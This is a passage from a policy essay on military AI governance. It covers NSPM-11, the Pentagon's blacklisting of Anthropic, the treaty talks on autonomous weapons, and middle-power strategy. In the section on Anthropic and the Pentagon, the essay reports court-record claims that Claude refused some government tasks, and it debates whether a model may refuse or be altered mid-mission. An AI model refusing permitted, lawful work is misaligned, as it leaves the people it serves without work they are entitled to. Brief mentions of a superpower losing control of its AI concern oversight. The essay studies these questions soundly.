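The limits that survived mostly repeat what American law already requires. Those that disappeared either went further than the law or spelled out what it meant in practice. Agencies may have kept some of them in internal rules or put them in the classified annex, but outsiders cannot check.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. Both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to be responsible for what AI does. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National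 Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights.

Horowitz is right about the principle of accountability, but it serves a different purpose from a list of banned uses. With a list, an officer knows beforehand that an untested program may not be used to estimate how many children are in a building. Accountability mostly matters afterwards, and only if somebody investigates. Horowitz himself doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

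The future of Directive 3000.09 is even less certain. Since 2012 it has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which restricts autonomous weapons without banning them. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach. The deadline for the update passed in early September, with no public sign of a new directive.

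### The order about companies

NSPM-11 also limits the companies that supply AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

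The memorandum's wording about preventing use is partly sensible, since commanders don't want a supplier to switch off a targeting system during a battle because its executives oppose the war. But the wording can also cover a company that states its restrictions openly before signing a contract. The memorandum doesn't define how many refusals make a pattern.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, distinguishes who controls a system once it is in use from what the government may lawfully do with it in his half of the Council on Foreign Relations article. He thinks the memorandum gives the government control. It leaves open who decides which uses are lawful, which could be the AI company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress.

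### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Nguyen and Horowitz both had Anthropic in mind. The company, which develops the Claude models, held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful use".

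Talks broke down in February 2026. On 27 February, Trump and Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, notes that the government normally reserves the supply chain risk label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The military nevertheless used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

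Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. They reached opposite results:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of it.
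- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. This law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation.

ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit judges' view that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. They rejected its free-speech claim because they believed the Pentagon had acted on the refused contract terms rather than on Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

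On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth, as Secretary of War, "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. No ruling had emerged by early December. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the appeals court's decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

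### Should a company set limits on an army?

Anthropic's case for its limits is partly technical. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

The Pentagon also replies that commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. If he is right, the restrictions are much broader than the two limits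 at the centre of the lawsuits, and many weapons manufacturers could hardly use Claude.

The underlying objection is about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If every supplier added its own moral conditions, soldiers would fight under differing rules set by people nobody had elected. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a company that refused to let its AI help defend Taiwan because it hoped to sell products in China.

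This objection is serious, but a company that refuses to sell something is not governing an army. A company that announces its conditions before signing leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, and the Pentagon did turn to other vendors. The objection is stronger once a model is part of classified systems that officers can't quickly replace, and stronger still if the company can change the model's behaviour during an operation. A reasonable compromise would let companies refuse uses in advance but not withdraw or alter a system during a mission. NSPM-11's rule against disabling systems could support that compromise, but its order to cancel contracts could easily defeat it.

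The phrase "all lawful use" also leaves disputes over surveillance unresolved. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a record of where millions of people go. A government lawyer might call this lawful while Anthropic calls it mass surveillance. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into defence and intelligence legislation, which would answer the democratic objection better than letting either a company or the Pentagon set them.

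Even someone who thinks the government should decide can doubt that a blacklist was the right response, since the Pentagon could have cancelled one contract instead. Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, told the court that Hegseth had announced the decision first and found reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that the ruling will discourage developers from building safeguards at all and could leave the government without access to advanced AI. The officials also pointed out that the Pentagon remained interested in Claude Mythos. The Pentagon could answer that it faces the same uncertainty in its weapons whether it buys Claude directly or a contractor does.

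*Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians also supported Anthropic and argued that its position conforms with Church teaching. Their argument is plausible because Pope Leo's encyclical forbids handing lethal decisions to machines. On the other side, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

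### Voluntary norms between armed forces

If fear of a rival without limits makes limits hard to accept, an agreement between armed forces should help. The United States proposed one in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, train the people who use them, test systems thoroughly, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding, and by late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped it before other states signed up.

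The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. About as many endorsed a "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

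Support shrank as the texts became more detailed, though the change of government in Washington probably contributed at least as much to the American absence. The summits may still help officers from different countries understand each other's procedures, but they have done little to reassure generals who worry about what China will do.

### The nuclear exception

In the Lima statement of November 2024, the United States and China agreed on one important limit, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but Russia had not.

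The Lima statement is short and has no means of verification. It is also narrower than the American framework of the previous month, which covered actions that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out. A president could comply with the Lima statement and still order retaliation because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, since a human would have made the decision.

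After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Bessent reported an understanding that seemed to extend the idea to all major military actions, but the Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Both countries can agree to this and still automate everything short of a "major" action. Seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the American military's twelfth combatant command, and *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that it is meant to expand the use of AI and drones. Congress had not passed two bills from Senator Mark Kelly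 that would protect human accountability and judgement in the armed forces.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Two days after Trump and Xi met, a UN conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

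Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 countries called an expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group agreed on a non-binding text in September 2026, but only after concessions. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a human check AI-chosen targets before a strike. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly to negotiate rules, according to Clubic. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

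Campaigners wanted the Geneva conference to set a one-year deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a ban on some autonomous weapons and controls on the rest. The ICRC likewise wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict those that target only objects. Its proposal would allow missile defences on warships, which weakens the objection that a treaty would leave sailors unprotected.

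Clubic counted 95 member states in favour of a treaty. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, and Russia insisted on removing any mention of negotiating a binding treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that early on 21 November, the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028.

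The dispute did not simply divide great powers from other states. China said it supported, or would at least consider, a new protocol, while Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, which all develop AI weapons, preferred a non-binding agreement. Reports conflict on France and Germany. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) listed both among 50 states that wanted a strict mandate to negotiate, but Antena 3's account of the result places them with the opponents of binding law. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and credited the Americans with looking for a compromise.

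The supporters could negotiate elsewhere without Russia, as other states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty might discourage some sales and make autonomous attacks on people less respectable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to carry them out.

### Why some limits last

The limits that have lasted are human control of nuclear weapons, the responsibility of commanders, the duty to test systems, and the ban on surveillance that is already unlawful. All of them suit the government that accepts them and put it at little disadvantage against rivals. A president doesn't want a machine to start a nuclear war, and a general doesn't want a weapon that fails. The limits that failed would have required a government to give up something it wanted, whether that was a use of Claude, a faster weapon, or freedom from a treaty.

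Most of the surviving limits also leave interpretation to the government, which decides what is "unlawful", how much human judgement is "appropriate" and which military action is "major". But vagueness can't fully explain why limits survive, because the nuclear limit is fairly specific. That limit probably lasted because both sides fear the same accident, so each wants the other to keep the promise even without much goodwill between them.

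How long a limit lasts also depends on its legal form. Biden's framework lasted just over nineteen months, because one president's memorandum can cancel another's. In December 2024, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 could rescind the framework's rule on nuclear weapons but not the law Congress passed. This supports Nguyen's case for legislation, though Horowitz worries that parts of the administration may not feel bound by what Congress decides.

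Under MAIM, a promise to spare hospitals from sabotage would have something in common with the nuclear limit, since every state has hospitals to protect. But a government preparing secret cyberattacks can't easily show that it is keeping the promise, and would be most tempted to break it when a rival seemed about to win.

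## Can middle powers pursue values and security together?

Middle powers have diplomatic or economic weight but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. Like most governments, they can neither build superintelligence nor stop others from building it. They need shared rules more than the superpowers do, but they need protection while those rules are missing. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney think middle powers can pursue both under a doctrine they call values-based realism.

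### The doctrine

Stubb developed the idea from Finland's experience beside a much larger neighbour. *The West's Last Chance* (2025) recounts how Finland lost a tenth of its territory to the Soviet Union and then compromised its Western values during the Cold War to avoid another attack. After the Cold War, Finland stayed out of NATO, partly because some Finns believed Russia would become a liberal democracy. Stubb takes no pride in the Cold War compromise, though it preserved Finland's independence, and he calls staying out of NATO a serious mistake.

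Under values-based realism, a government commits to freedom, fundamental rights and international rules, but accepts that other countries have different histories and cultures and still works with them. Stubb calls some values nonnegotiable, including human rights, the protection of minorities, democracy and the rule of law.

He also gives a reason why values and interests should support each other: "A multilateral world makes the common good a self-interest." A small state gains security by upholding rules that apply to every country, but has to look after itself when a few great powers make deals without it. This helps explain how values and interests could be complementary, as Peters claims, though the explanation is weaker for a superpower, which can often get its way without rules.

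Carney took up the term in January 2026 in a speech to the World Economic Forum, *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026). He said that the rules-based order had always been partly a fiction, because the strongest countries exempted themselves, and that great powers now use trade and finance to coerce others. A middle power that negotiates alone with a great power is in a weak position, so Carney proposed "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, while Canada doubled its defence spending. He also asked middle powers to apply the same standards to allies and rivals. On AI, he said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

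Carney and Stubb later wrote a joint article for The Economist. In the passages that asator reproduces in *Wertebasierter Realismus*, they want to integrate deeply with countries that share their values and cooperate more warily with the rest, rejecting both "wishful multilateralism" and "cold realpolitik". Their only suggestion about AI is that coalitions could improve safety and access by using members' strengths in fields such as quantum computing and energy.

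### Adopt, share or compete?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) offers a much more detailed plan. Its starting point is that five American companies will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, and no group of middle powers can match that. Brookings therefore recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each kept control of how it used the results. Members would get access in return for what they contributed.

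Joint procurement is the most promising part of this plan. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, 200 times the public money offered in the EU's current tender for large AI computing centres. European, Japanese and South Korean governments could commit a fixed share of certain purchases, such as AI for power grids, and open their tenders to one another's suppliers. Companies could then borrow against the guaranteed orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had binding orders from its first customers, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of standards work but no rival to the American companies.

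Brookings would start with hospitals, railways and other critical systems, where buyers may care more about who controls the equipment than about its price. Values and security align fairly well in these systems. A hospital that buys from a supplier subject to a legal system it trusts can better protect its patients' privacy and its own operations.

The plan would still leave middle powers dependent on others. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a good starting point, is developing AI for robots and factories but plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. Brookings puts the cost of a credible joint effort at several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible public funds would provide tens of billions. The United States might also object. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling countries they could not combine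 Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. The letter seems aimed at China's new AI organization, but its wording could also cover a middle-power coalition.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Ball (2026) prioritize adoption. They argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Adapting frontier models costs much less than building them, but it works only while someone is willing to supply them.

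In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, wrote that Washington had acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and had cut off its allies as "mere collateral damage". Leicht still thinks the best approach is adoption combined with bargaining for secure access. But Leicht accepts that a country would need its own frontier system, however much it cost, if frontier AI brings a decisive advantage and American policy stays this volatile.

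The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes sharing that cost among the EU, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and others, partly by backing new methods that might need less money. But a successful club would add another competitor to the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors increase the danger.

Which plan is best depends on how powerful AI becomes. Adoption is probably enough if AI resembles earlier technologies. Brookings's plan makes most sense if AI becomes essential to the economy without giving anyone the power to dominate the rest. If superintelligence gives its owner that power, having a few secure railways and hospitals won't protect other countries' independence.

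### A coalition for testing

The clearest use of variable geometry in AI so far came on 21 September 2026, when Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the joint statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, including Carney. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

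The signatories differ widely in their politics. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) counts Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the non-democracies. Kazakhstan, another signatory, belongs to both Pax Silica and China's AI organization. These governments can agree that someone should test a model that might break into their banks, even though they would struggle to agree on free speech.

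The breadth of the coalition also limits what it can ask for. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organizers deliberately avoided calling for a slowdown or pause. Stubb personally prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, but left the new body's form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. He hopes that the United States and China will join. Neither had signed at the launch, nor had Britain or France, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds.

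Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and to make developers liable. Governments could do both while they negotiate, and the signatories in the EU have little excuse for waiting.

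### Canada as a test case

Canada's record at home is less impressive than Carney's speech. *Canada's Principled and Pragmatic AI Opportunity* (2026), an OpenCanada article by a participant in a Canadian youth forum on AI, accuses the government of "performing the rituals of great power rivalry". In autumn 2025 the government gave the public 30 days to comment on its plans for AI. In an open letter, 120 experts and advocates and over 40 civil-society groups rejected this process and complained of "contrived urgency". The government's AI task force had no representatives of human-rights or civil-liberties groups, and the consultation survey's questions were mainly about competitiveness and investment.

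The article also criticizes the growth of data centres. Alberta encourages data-centre operators to build their own gas-fired power plants, which could double emissions from the province's electricity sector. The federal government has not told provinces how to divide scarce clean energy or limit these emissions, although Carney reaffirmed Canada's commitment to sustainability at Davos.

The charge that Canada is copying the superpowers is only partly fair. Canada can build data centres to make its hospitals less dependent on American ones without seeking dominance, and Carney always said that the country needed strength at home. Alberta also makes its own decisions about electricity. The consultation is harder to defend, because no rival was about to overtake Canada within 30 days, and rushing public input is a typical effect of the race thinking that Abiri criticizes.

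The article's alternative is "green, ethical, and sovereign AI", which it says will attract customers and coalition partners. It calls the principled and pragmatic paths "complementary, not competing". Like Peters, it assumes this too quickly. Canada does have an advantage in clean energy, since 85% of its electricity is already emissions-free. But Brookings notes that anyone can get near-frontier Chinese models very cheaply, and many buyers will choose those over an ethical Canadian product unless a law or procurement rule stops them.

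Canada's diplomacy is also ambiguous. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. But BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* notes Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States could lead an AI coalition, just after Washington cut off Anthropic's models. Carney could argue that a safety coalition without the Americans would leave out most of the leading developers. He could answer the charge of hypocrisy better if Canada imposed at home the mandatory testing that he asked companies to accept in September.

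### Is it a false choice?

Michael Manulak, who teaches international affairs at Carleton University, thinks Carney and Stubb have misunderstood multilateralism. *The False Choice Behind Values-Based Realism* (Manulak, 2026) argues that it is a way for governments to organize their power and resources, including for selfish ends. Roosevelt and Churchill built the United Nations with Stalin to prevent another world war, though they had no illusions about his morals. Manulak wants middle powers to put their effort into the UN instead of dozens of small coalitions.

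In *Speech by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb*, given to Finnish ambassadors in August 2026, Stubb (2026) says that coalitions of the willing, when used properly, support multilateral cooperation and help it grow. The September statement fits this description, because a small group wrote it and then asked all UN members to act.

So the two sides disagree less than Manulak's title suggests, and the history helps the case for combining values with security. Manulak is still right that coalitions have to lead to global regulation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar warning that ad hoc coalitions cannot deliver global regulation of problems such as nuclear proliferation. Middle powers cannot limit superintelligence by making rules only for themselves, although a dozen of them can share a testing laboratory.

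### Which value gives way?

A more serious weakness of the doctrine is that Stubb doesn't explain how to decide which values to give up when values clash with security or with each other. He calls human rights nonnegotiable, but also writes that a state must sometimes set aside some values to protect others or to survive. He had already acknowledged in a 2024 speech at the University of Tartu that compromise may be necessary.

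Finland faced such a choice when, along with Poland and the Baltic states, it announced that it would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because it feared a Russian invasion. Canada had led the campaign for that treaty in the 1990s. Benner's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026) cites the withdrawals as one sign of how far the old order has decayed. Benner thinks "hedging" would be a more honest name for the doctrine, because in it interests come first and values are "an optional add-on". Benner also notes that Carney announced a strategic partnership with China shortly before he urged others at Davos to live in truth.

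Zachary Paikin of the Quincy Institute adds that being both principled and pragmatic is "a formula for justifying almost any policy". In *Months On, Carney's Variable Geometry Remains Welcome but Insufficient*, he says he thinks Carney failed his own test of equal standards when the United States attacked Iran. Narcity's *Finnish president says Canada is on pragmatic path* likewise describes Carney as avoiding direct criticism of Washington and Beijing.

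The landmine treaty is a bad precedent for AI. Any government with a dangerous neighbour will make compromises, and if a frightened democracy can abandon a ban on mines, it can abandon a ban on autonomous weapons for the same reason. A government could make its principles more credible by stating beforehand which limits it would keep even under threat and putting them into law.

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, suggests something similar for coalitions in *Carney's Variable Geometry Needs Constraints in the AI Age* (2026). He agrees that AI needs different partners for chips, energy and model safety, but warns that flexible deals can let the owners of computing power shape the standards. He wants every coalition to follow certain rules, including basic legal protections, honest procurement, open accounting for subsidies and security standards for critical infrastructure.

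Existing agreements are looser than that. In November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which covers computing, military AI, safety testing and international governance. It combines a values-based framework and a security strategy in one document, but commits the ministers only to "explore" cooperation. It also doesn't specify whether the results of safety tests would restrict the military systems the two countries might develop.

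### Would the developers listen?

At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Middle powers depend on developers' goodwill even to test their models. The National's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI, middle powers must find a workaround* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld a new model from Britain's AI institute that summer, for the first time.

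PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that middle powers admit AI products to their markets only if the developers accept testing before deployment and independent audits. Suppose these requirements would cost a developer 5% of its revenue from a new model, mainly through delay. A country that supplies 2% of that revenue has little influence alone, because the developer would lose less by leaving. If twelve such countries acted together, leaving would cost the developer 24% of the revenue, and it would probably accept the requirements.

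This should work reasonably well for products, but it has less effect on a company that keeps its best model in-house to speed up its own research. The United States could also retaliate, and Brookings expects that it might attach conditions to chip exports or use its military alliances to discourage members. Middle powers have some leverage too, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines vital for producing advanced chips. Brookings advises against using such leverage as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation a coalition should avoid.

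To withstand pressure, members would have to help whichever of them the superpowers punished first. Benner sees little sign of this. Canada and Europe did not show clear, measurable solidarity with Japan when China punished it over its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Nine months after Carney's speech, Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* called the response to the speech "distinctly patchy" and noted that middle powers don't agree on which countries qualify as middle powers, let alone which should lead.

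### Deterrence by the middle powers

Two AI-safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose a more drastic plan, in which most middle powers would jointly deter anyone from building superintelligence. Their summary, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, calls the usual alternative the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. It must also hope that the superpower doesn't lose control of its AI, over which the middle power has little or no say.

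Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, reports that the plan would include threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in a former ally. Leicht calls the plan "admirably honest" about what it would take, but sees no way the United States would let other countries dictate its AI policy, since defying them would be an easy political win for an American president.

The plan is a version of MAIM with a better claim to serve the common good, because the states making the threat would give up superintelligence themselves. But many of these states rely on the United States for protection. Finland's defence depends on NATO's deterrence, including nuclear weapons, so a Finnish threat against American data centres would endanger the alliance that protects Finland from Russia. Governments that would not even ask for a pause in September are very unlikely to threaten sabotage.

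Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting crushed by superintelligence* proposes a plan that accepts American leadership. Middle powers would stay useful by building factories, robots and chips, and those with nuclear weapons would keep the ability to retaliate. They would use this influence to insist that any American superintelligence refuse orders to crush them. This is a much smaller demand than a ban, and an American government might agree to it in exchange for supplies it needs. But other countries would need to be able to check how the system was trained, and the UN's scientific panel found that nobody yet has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI.

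## Did nuclear diplomacy combine common benefit with deterrence?

In 1945, most countries had as little control over nuclear weapons as they now have over frontier AI. The United States had the only bombs, and the Soviet Union was racing to build its own. Over the next thirty years, diplomats made four major attempts to pursue a common good under the threat of nuclear war. Their results are a test of the Harmel Report's claim that military strength can make agreement possible.

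### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the American negotiations, presented his plan to a UN commission in June 1946. "Now, if ever, is the time to act for the common good," he said in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. It would license and inspect the rest, and help countries use atomic energy peacefully.

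This arrangement would have made inspection easier. Only the authority could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one would have known it was a violation without having to work out whether the owner wanted electricity or bombs.

Baruch took most of the plan from a report that experts, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written for the State Department. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the experts wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. A government tempted to seize the plants on its territory would know that its rivals could seize theirs. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, explains that the experts deliberately avoided discussing punishment because they didn't want to suggest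 mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added swift penalties and insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape them.

The two sides could not agree on the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working, but the authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, at the start. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. He argued that the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing.

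Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. The Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to disarm before they could be sure that Stalin was not building a bomb.

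The veto received more attention than it deserved. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had little room to compromise because he had told Americans so often that the veto was crucial.

In December 1946, the commission voted for Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented their adoption. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Many American officials thought they could stay ahead for years and saw the bomb as a "winning weapon". In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved adding international inspection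 to the Soviet proposal. A scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position looked weak without it. Forty years later, Gromyko concluded that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had known that Truman wouldn't either.

The Baruch Plan is the closest historical example of combining common benefit with deterrence, since it put benefits, inspection and punishment in one proposed treaty. It failed partly because it required the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to make itself vulnerable first. Both the American and Soviet governments kept talking about peace for propaganda after they had lost interest in an agreement.

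### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan than Baruch's. In *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) asked the nuclear powers to give some of their uranium and fissile material (the material that can sustain a nuclear explosion) to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The plan left out Baruch's demands for ownership and punishment, and Eisenhower recommended it partly because it could start before anyone agreed on worldwide inspection.

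In the same speech, Eisenhower warned that American retaliation could devastate an attacker's country. He didn't make the offer and the threat depend on each other, which made the offer easy to accept but did nothing to restrain the arms race. The American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during his presidency, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*.

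The offer also served American interests. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon win friends in the developing world by sharing peaceful nuclear technology, and they wanted to share it first. Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* describes the programme as "neither wholly utopian nor baldly pragmatic", which seems fair, since some officials also sincerely believed that atomic power would end famines.

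This optimism helped India develop a nuclear device. In 1955 the United States sold India ten tons of heavy water, which some reactors need to operate, for a reactor that would not be ready for it for another four years. That September, the physicist Isidor Rabi told a State Department adviser that without effective controls, even India would start making weapons once it had plutonium. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear programme, called the safeguards on a power reactor more or less an insult to his country's peaceful intentions. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from the reactor that had received the heavy water. Israel and Pakistan also diverted American assistance to military uses.

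Atoms for Peace led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and to inspections of nuclear trade. The Arms Control Association credits these tools with helping to stop military diversion in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. Given this record, the critic Leonard Beaton was too harsh in calling the programme one of "the most inexplicable political fantasies in history" (quoted in Hymans, 2023).

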